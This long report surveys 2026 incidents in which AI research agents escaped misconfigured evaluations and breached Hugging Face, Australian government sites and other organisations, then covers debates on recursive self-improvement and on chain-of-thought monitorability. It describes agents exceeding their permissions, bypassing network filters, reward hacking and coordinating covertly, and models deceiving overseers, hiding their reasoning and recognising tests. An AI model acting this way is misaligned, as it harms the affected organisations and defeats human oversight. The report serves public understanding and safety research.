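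On October 6, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his testimony to a parliamentary committee in Sydney by apologising. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said that the company had waited in order to understand more of the facts, but now thought it better to warn people with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he described the breach as "not super-sophisticated" but agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email.

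By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. It had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving misaligned agents, and was spending over US$500,000 a day searching its records back to November 2025. The number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard a developer looks, so companies that have reported fewer may simply have searched less.

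### Breaches at other developers

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches in 2026. On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, beginning in April. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian committee that the company knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

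UK AISI found similar behaviour in its own cyber tests, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). This rate is useful because most disclosures give only a number of victims. OpenAI's search covered billions of runs, so 100 affected organisations could result from a very low rate of misbehaviour. A low rate makes any single agent less worrying, but developers run so many agents that many organisations can still be affected.

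### A bad test or a loss of control

Many of the problems at OpenAI were ordinary security failures. The company gave agents tasks that may be impossible, removed their safeguards, and connected supposedly separate machines to a single server with a shared password. OpenAI staff saw alerts but let the tests continue. Hugging Face users had also left working credentials exposed on the internet. Anthropic's description of its own evaluations as misconfigured points to similar problems.

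OpenAI's technical report calls the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of circumstances. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the company found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. Some of the victims also judged the attack mildly. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, Fortune (2026) reported. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

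These facts explain how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them sooner, but they explain less well why nearly all the agents on the board joined an attack that many of them had recognised as out of bounds. OpenAI found part of the explanation in the research model's training. In one training run, the model increasingly probed its surroundings for things it was not supposed to use, and it was rewarded for tasks it completed that way. The more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during training. The agents brought these habits to the test, so a better test would have hidden the habits without removing them.

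OpenAI's repairs in early July also failed. It resumed testing on July 7, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the server software. Ordinary security work, which is largely fixing known flaws and watching for known signs of attack, doesn't work well against a system that can find new flaws faster than staff can understand the last ones.

The attack also helps to answer whether a model could succeed against a defended network, which the UK tests of Mythos Preview had left open. Earlier evidence came only from a simulation, whereas Hugging Face was a working company with staff watching its systems. Agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours, and Hugging Face shut them out the following day. OpenAI concludes that agents can now attack "hardened production environments".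 That may be too strong, since exposed credentials gave the agents a head start and OpenAI has a reason to describe its victim as well protected.

The Medicare case is the hardest to blame on bad test design. Agents in ExploitGym have instructions to hack something, so one that hacks the wrong target has at least stayed close to its instructions. The agent in the Medicare case was given a question about health spending, which did not call for a break-in. But it was running without the safeguards in customers' versions, so the case does not show that a commercial product would do the same.

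OpenAI's argument from its commercial safeguards has a similar limit. It is reassuring for customers, though it rests on the company's early tests of its own product. But developers have to train models and measure their abilities before adding those safeguards, and these agents escaped at that stage. If a hundredfold reduction also held for 700 attackers, seven would remain. A single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, so seven might have been enough to start an attack, though probably not one as large.

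On balance, the evidence indicates that OpenAI could not reliably contain its most capable agents in mid-2026. It does not show that containment is impossible, because the company had neglected some basic precautions and its own monitoring might have caught the problem in May.

The evidence for existential risk is much weaker. To pose that risk, agents would have to pursue something more lasting than a good score, or pursue a score in ways that people could not stop. Hugging Face stopped the remaining agents by cutting off their access, and some noted the loss and waited. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, which is the most important question for anyone reasoning from this attack to a larger one. The attack does weaken an old reason for confidence, that people would notice a dangerous system in time and be able to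 switch it off, because OpenAI didn't notice until a week after its agents had broken into another company.

OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" and as evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can take dangerous actions that no human directed. It did not mention extinction in that passage. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press report, describes lawmakers whose worries about the incident extended to "existential risk".

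### Pauses in training

By July 23, OpenAI had shut down all known uses of the research model's family, and it found and stopped one more version on July 29. On August 18, it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra*. Both the attack and preliminary evidence about Astra's cyber skill contributed to these delays. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

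Another escape followed within a month. On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to this escape, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Querying a chatbot is trivial compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but it happened after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its barriers, which makes it difficult to regard the July breach as an isolated lapse.

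Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published what its board knew and when, or whether the board ordered any of the pauses. OpenAI's technical report describes regular updates to executive leadership during the response.

### What official bodies did

US Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a letter to Altman dated September 9. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he asked 16 questions, demanded answers and documents by October 1, and called the decision to continue testing "reckless". MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes his most serious charge, that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and continued testing.

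Hawley relied on the report by Wijk and colleagues, which does not establish when OpenAI knew. The company's technical report partly supports him. On June 27, its on-call staff knew that agents were using an improvised message board and let the test run. OpenAI restarted the test on July 7, after its security leaders had learned that agents had seized control of a server. But those leaders apparently did not understand what the agents' messages meant, so Hawley's word "knew" is accurate for some staff but doubtful for the people who decided to restart the test.

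The day after Hawley's letter, Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information they could use to judge the safety of its models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. He was responding both to the breach and to wider concerns, including Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that week.

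A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If that is correct, the inquiry was not a reaction to the incident.

None of these bodies had investigators inside OpenAI while the evidence was fresh. In July, METR had argued for much fuller independent inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's remedies would work. METR estimated that such an inquiry could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. The inquiry that took place lasted six days and neither traced the misbehaviour to training runs nor judged the remedies.

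Australia's response went furthest. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on November 10. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, so outsiders cannot check why the reviewers recommended a new regulator after a breach that Albanese considered minor. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on incident reporting, which asks the government only to "consider" making it mandatory.

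The government also began considering whether to create an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had broken no existing law. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

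## AI doing AI research: the warnings about self-improvement, 2026

In September 2026, researchers at rival companies and at universities warned that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building AI systems. They feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all joined in, although no single alarming result had prompted the warnings. The breaches, by contrast, had given officials particular events to investigate.

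One reason is that faster AI research would bring every other danger forward, leaving specialists less time to prepare, whichever threat they consider worst. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, who studies the subject at the research organisation Forethought, says the period when the most extreme risks emerge is when it is "most important to go slowly and cautiously". The trend is also harder to fix than a single dangerous skill, because a developer can block a model's answers about viruses but has no comparable filter for the speed of its own research. Because the trend affects the whole industry, staff at rival companies had the same complaint.

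The attack on Hugging Face also seems to have contributed to the warnings, by making people readier to speak publicly about a trend they already knew about. After the attack, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too rapidly, according to *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times.

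### The feedback argument

Only a few thousand people do research on frontier models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because a developer can run many copies of an AI system at once. Those copies would help build better systems, which would then do the next round of research.

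Whether this process speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort doubles too. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency is twice as hard as the last, while the doubled workforce makes progress 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

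| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 30 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 2 years |

If r is above 1, the intervals keep shrinking. With an r of 1.2, they add up to less than eight years, however many doublings there are. This is the mathematical idea behind an "intelligence explosion", which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. No physical system can do that, so the model has to fail at some point, and the practical question is how far AI progresses before it does.

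With an r of 1.2, dramatic progress takes years. Fitting years of progress into months requires either a much higher r or a jump in research speed at the start, when millions of automated researchers join a few thousand people. If that jump made research ten times as fast, every time in the table would be a tenth as long. Ten doublings would take about seven months with an r of 1.2 and about three years with an r of 0.7. Progress could therefore be fast for a while without a self-sustaining loop, so an r below 1 would not by itself be very reassuring.

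The model makes three large assumptions: AI does every part of the research, including judging which ideas are worth trying; r stays constant; and researchers have unlimited computing power for their experiments. The last is probably the least realistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of models only 10%. If the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold without a matching increase in chips, most of them will have to wait for computing time.

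AI may also speed up only some of the necessary work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", which stop when the process AI can't improve accounts for most of the computing power used. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI progress could accelerate on tasks where a computer can check the answer and much less on others.

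Nobody has measured r well. Cunningham and colleagues show that under steady growth it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The estimates they collect put efficiency gains at 3, 3.5 or 10 times a year. If research effort grew as fast as the total supply of AI chips, about 3.3 times a year, r would be roughly 0.9, 1.05 or 1.9. A value of 0.9 implies that progress would slow down, and 1.9 implies a rapid explosion. A forum post, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, criticises the published claims for relying on weak data and badly specified models. It finds suggestive but highly uncertain evidence that returns are high enough for an explosion, and recommends targeted experiments.

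### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic produced the most quoted figure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. "Led" means that Claude completed the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

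OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. The same day, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Constantin (2026) in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

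Each company measured itself using its own definitions, so the results are hard to compare. Anthropic estimated a share of all its research, while OpenAI described how long a task its system could manage. A count of agent-workdays is weaker evidence than either, because an agent can run all day without contributing much.

Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work would not show how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed in this way, AI would have to take over at least half the work. The real gain could be larger if staff spend the time they save on more valuable work, or smaller because people have to check what Claude has done. Researchers were alarmed mainly by the rise from almost nothing in five months. That rise is striking if the ratings are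 consistent, though the first quarter of the work may have been the easiest to hand over.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* also relies on these figures, citing both companies' claims as its main evidence that automation is advancing quickly. The paper has 22 authors, many of them distinguished, but it does not add an independent measurement.

Companies preparing to sell shares have a reason to exaggerate how powerful their systems are. The Attack Surface, a newsletter that interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities about self-improvement, acknowledges this incentive and the industry's history of overpromising, but concludes that dismissing the idea as hype is no longer safe. Willison (2026) responded more sardonically to OpenAI's announcements, joking that September 6 must be "RSI day" at the company and that recursive self-improvement (RSI)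 was its new AGI (artificial general intelligence).

### The warnings of September 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called *An Alien Mind* on the day of the research-intern announcement. He wrote that current systems already showed signs of taking part in their own development. He urged extreme caution and asked developers to slow down voluntarily until shared safety standards were in place, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He also wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety rules. Because Pachocki runs OpenAI's research, he could judge its pace better than most outsiders and had some power to slow it himself.

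Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 attracted far more attention. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Colleagues wrote in a company chat that he had only made public what they had all been saying. Coxon told an interviewer that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face had increased his fear that models were developing faster than companies could control them. He did not base his decision to leave on any one test result, and described it as "mostly a gradual emotional thing".

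Others then gave their views under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all", and Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down. These statements are evidence of what informed people believe, but they do not follow from the automation figures. Faster research leads to extinction only if it produces systems that people cannot control and that go on to kill everyone. Hubinger's estimate has to include his judgement about those further steps, which nobody has measured.

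Employees also organised, and some urged their executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the speed of frontier development, had over 1,100 signatories at its launch. The From Inside website published individual testimonies. The Straits Times reported that some researchers were by then joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

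Dario Amodei joined them on September 12 with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and that developers had to improve their models more slowly. Under his plan, developers would admit outside evaluators to work inside their companies, agree among themselves on the pace of progress, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk also endorsed the essay.

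The second part was harder, even for chief executives who wanted it. Companies feared that an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. They also worried that Chinese developers would overtake them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go public within a year. Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, which is a much weaker promise than slowing down alone. Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to set the pace together. These obstacles help explain why people who worked for the developers addressed so many of their warnings to governments.

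In a September 23 briefing, Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that AI could be a risk to everyone, according to the Associated Press. The briefing fit the third part of Amodei's plan, cooperation between countries. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern neural networks, briefed the US Congress. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already called Coxon's resignation and the statements that followed "a wake-up call" and said Congress should create an AI regulator.

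The most detailed requests came on September 28, in the paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The three company scientists signed in a personal capacity. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek account of the paper, lists what the group asked of governments:

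- to place auditors inside frontier companies and require regular reports on the share of research that AI does, the speed of progress, research spending, and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions;
- to develop ways of controlling an acceleration, such as safety requirements, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and the power to stop dangerous experiments;
- to prepare emergency plans before an acceleration begins.

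Chan and colleagues describe three dangers. Capabilities might grow faster than society can adapt, causing harms such as AI-assisted pandemics. Very powerful systems might permanently escape human control. A small lead in AI might also become a decisive advantage for one company or country, and the prospect of this might start an international conflict. Permanent loss of control would count as existential, while the other dangers could be catastrophic without threatening humanity's survival.

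The group acknowledged that hardware limits, the difficulty of automating all research and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, based her headline on the urgent part of the group's argument, that governments may have little time to act once an acceleration starts. A South Korean newspaper report by 최 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”*, presents extinction as the extreme case, but its headline links an intelligence explosion to the end of humanity without that qualification.

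### Pachocki's proposal for a common limit

Pachocki's September essay had asked developers to slow down. On November 22 he published another, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which suggested how they might decide when to do so. He proposed to other developers that they agree not to build models beyond a common limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He did not specify the first limit or when it would apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

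The limit would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Developers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token and average the results over many tokens. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss, and a lower number means better predictions. OpenAI calculates it on parts of its internal code that it keeps out of training.

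Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI found transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models that scored below 0.8. After upgrading to a model at about 0.76, OpenAI began getting answers to long-standing mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

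With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, while 0.76 means about 47%. An improvement of only ten percentage points separated a fluent chatbot from a system that solves open problems in mathematics. This supports Pachocki's claim that developers can't predict what will emerge at the next level. It also makes a limit hard to choose, because the score doesn't show which abilities are dangerous.

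Pachocki acknowledged several of the measure's weaknesses. Developers test on different data, so their scores can't be compared directly, and a model that writes out its reasoning becomes more capable without any improvement in perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more powerful system, which is why he wanted other measurements as well. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI also objected that companies' scores are not comparable, and that researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that a low score does not prove accuracy.

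Simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. The essay mattered to the debate on self-improvement because Pachocki forecast that AI might start finding such ideas quickly, producing a rapid series of fundamental advances "as soon as 2027". He expected AI to help with safety research too, but probably not enough to keep up. He drew an analogy to mathematics, where progress had been sudden. However, a machine can often check a proof with little computation, while testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment, so research on training may not speed up as abruptly.

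Altman praised the essay and endorsed common limits. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that earlier in November he had said it would be "very bad" if companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no reports that any other developer had agreed to the proposal. Rivals might suspect that a common ceiling would protect whoever was ahead when it took effect. However, OpenAI had no commercial reason to publish the scores, which gave rivals useful information about its progress.

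### Evidence against a self-sustaining loop

The loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster in 2026 than before. In a footnote, Pachocki attributed this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. This is fairly strong evidence for doubting that an intelligence explosion has begun, because a company that wanted to dramatise self-improvement would have been tempted to give AI more of the credit. He added, however, that AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

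Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, likewise reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Seven weeks later, Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which also covers progress the company expects but has not yet seen. Anthropic was therefore warning investors about a forecast rather than a measured doubling.

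Cunningham and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to test for a self-improvement loop. They define acceleration as self-sustaining if it would continue even after the number of human researchers, training computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. Whether this happens depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research and how much that extra research improves AI again, so full automation is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient.

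They measured AI capability on an index published by Epoch AI. They calculated that the acceleration can sustain itself only if each one-point rise makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since developers introduced coding agents. Over ten points, gains of 9% would make research about 2.4 times as productive, while gains of 15% would make it 4 times as productive. They concluded that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain the acceleration, though they found ample evidence that the effect was growing.

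They emphasise that the calculation is rough. The 9% comes from reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, and people can misjudge their own speed. Developers have published almost nothing on how much computing power their automated researchers use. A moderate error in either number could close the gap between 9% and 15%. Still, the estimate is consistent with the absence of a doubling at Anthropic. It is also better evidence than the share of work that Claude leads, because it concerns the effect on research output.

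Direct tests of AI as a researcher also found limits. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. The agents seem to have lacked research judgement more than technical skill, the bottleneck that Cunningham and colleagues call "lack of taste". Two case studies can't establish a general rule, and the original authors may have judged the results harshly because they had already answered the questions themselves.

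Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September that the data did not show the expected acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, models were improving at tests without becoming much better at the work those tests should predict. But scores on a test that gives no credit for partial success can stay flat for some time and then rise quickly once models can finish the tasks, so such a test may give little advance warning.

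Some forecasters still expect an intelligence explosion. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to the update's title, the explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all". Sceptics and these forecasters can accept the same measurements, since they mostly disagree about whether the feedback will keep strengthening. On the evidence available by November, AI was clearly speeding up parts of AI research, but nobody had shown that it could sustain an acceleration by itself.

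AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues want governments to make reporting of similar indicators compulsory. A government that collected them would learn whether the gap between 9% and 15% was closing, and would no longer have to rely on developers to decide when to warn it.

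## Models that hide their reasoning: published tests and the leak of November 2026

Outsiders can get some idea of how fast AI research is moving from computing budgets and release dates, but learning how a model tends to behave depends much more on what it writes. For instance, most of what is known about the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face comes from their chains of thought. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found signs that models were becoming harder to monitor this way. In November 2026, the news site Axios reported claims from insiders that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were already giving false accounts of their reasoning.

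A developer can add a safeguard against a model's dangerous skill and test whether the safeguard holds, but tests of every kind become less informative when overseers can no longer tell why a model acted as it did. A model with a low virology score may have underperformed on purpose, and a monitor that recorded no incidents for a month may have missed some. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, considers how this could affect audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. The report draws on 25 expert interviews.

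Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a dangerous tendency to deceive, and that a test catches 90% of those models and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has about a 1.1% chance of having the tendency (0.01 ÷ 0.91). If the test catches only half of them, the chance is 5.3%, and if it catches none, the chance is 10%, the same as without the test. The developer sees the same pass in each case, so a drop in the test's detection rate is easy to miss, even though it affects every conclusion that depends on the test.

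### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 "either internally or externally" because it deceived so often. Apollo had put the model into staged scenarios, most of which instructed it to pursue some goal at any cost and gave it a chance to do so by deceiving the people in charge. The model tried to write self-spreading malicious programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic published the advice in May 2025, in the system card for the finished model.

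Customers never used the early version that Apollo had warned about. Anthropic blamed the results largely on a fault that made this version obey harmful instructions far too readily. The company reduced the problem before release and concluded from its own later tests that the finished model deceived about as often as other recent Claude models.

Few customers tell a model to reach a goal at any cost, so Apollo's results are a poor guide to how often the model would deceive an ordinary user. They are more relevant to a company's internal use of models, where developers run persistent agents with few safeguards, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

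### What models leave out of their reasoning

In July 2025, 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper about monitoring a model's written reasoning as a safeguard. The reasoning can reveal an "intent to misbehave" before the model acts, but the researchers saw no guarantee that this would continue, as Al-Sibai reported in *Top AI Researchers Concerned They're Losing the Ability to Understand*. Depending on how developers train them, future models might not need to write their reasoning down, or might disguise it once they recognise that someone is reading it. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper. Bowen Baker of OpenAI, one of its writers, said the safeguard "could go away in a few years" if people did not concentrate on it.

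Researchers already knew that the safeguard was imperfect. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), published that April, researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints.

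The 25% figure may overstate the problem, because leaving out a hint is different from inventing a reason. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness (how well the written reasoning reflects what influenced the answer). Even so, a monitor that relied on models to mention their shortcuts would have missed most of those shortcuts.

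Developers also face a trade-off. Rewarding a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers, a method called process supervision, may make the model safer, but it can also teach the model to write what its trainers like to read. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but fragile, and concedes that process supervision may be the right choice even if it makes monitoring worse.

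### Models that recognise a test

Deception tests are most informative when the model doesn't realise it is being tested. OpenAI, working with Apollo, followed one model through reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The share of test runs in which the model wrote that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. Nobody set out to teach it this, so the habit seems to have come from general training.

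The experiment measured only what the model wrote. The model may have recognised other tests without mentioning it, in which case 20.6% is too low. It may also have mentioned in passing that it might be in a test and then ignored the possibility. If later models write down less of their reasoning, this measure could fall while their awareness of being tested grows.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, also from Apollo and OpenAI, examined whether such awareness changes behaviour in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed mentions of a test from the model's chains of thought, and rarer when they added such mentions.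 Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

More recent figures suggest that models distinguish tests from ordinary work to some extent. In November 2026, OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Exame reported that, depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding agent. Some models evidently suspect a test fairly often when there isn't one, which may make them behave better with customers too. But the gap is wide enough that good behaviour in that test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

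Staged scenarios are therefore better evidence that a behaviour is possible than of how often it will happen. They can understate the rate, because a model may hide a bad tendency if the scenario looks like a test, or overstate it, because a model may treat an implausible scenario as a game and do something it would not do for a real user. The breaches of real networks in 2026 make it harder to dismiss the staged results as play-acting, but most of those agents lacked commercial safeguards, so the breaches do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use either.

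### GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the company was using a technique that would make its models reveal less of their thinking. Gary Marcus objected in *Red Alert* (2026) that this was the wrong direction for a company that had admitted better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI itself reported that Astra was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models. Mills wrote in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor.

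These two trends can produce a misleading record. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an older model misbehaves in 10 of every 10,000 tasks and its monitor catches 90% of the cases. The developer records nine incidents and misses one. A newer model misbehaves half as often, but its monitor catches only 50% of the cases, so the developer records an average of 2.5 incidents and misses another 2.5. Recorded incidents have fallen by 72% even though undetected incidents have more than doubled.

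OpenAI had described ways of measuring monitorability in an earlier paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). In one kind of test, researchers change something in the prompt, such as by adding a hint, and see whether a second model can tell from the chain of thought that the change affected the answer. The paper found that reading the reasoning generally worked much better than looking at actions and answers alone.

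UK AISI got the opposite result with Astra. In a security simulation, it had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, check records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have supplied innocent explanations that the monitor accepted, or the extra text may have buried the relevant action. The institute also noted that models from the same family may share blind spots. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card doesn't explain why the monitor did worse or give the number of records. If the monitor saw the same records both times, there must have been at least 37 of them to produce those percentages, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

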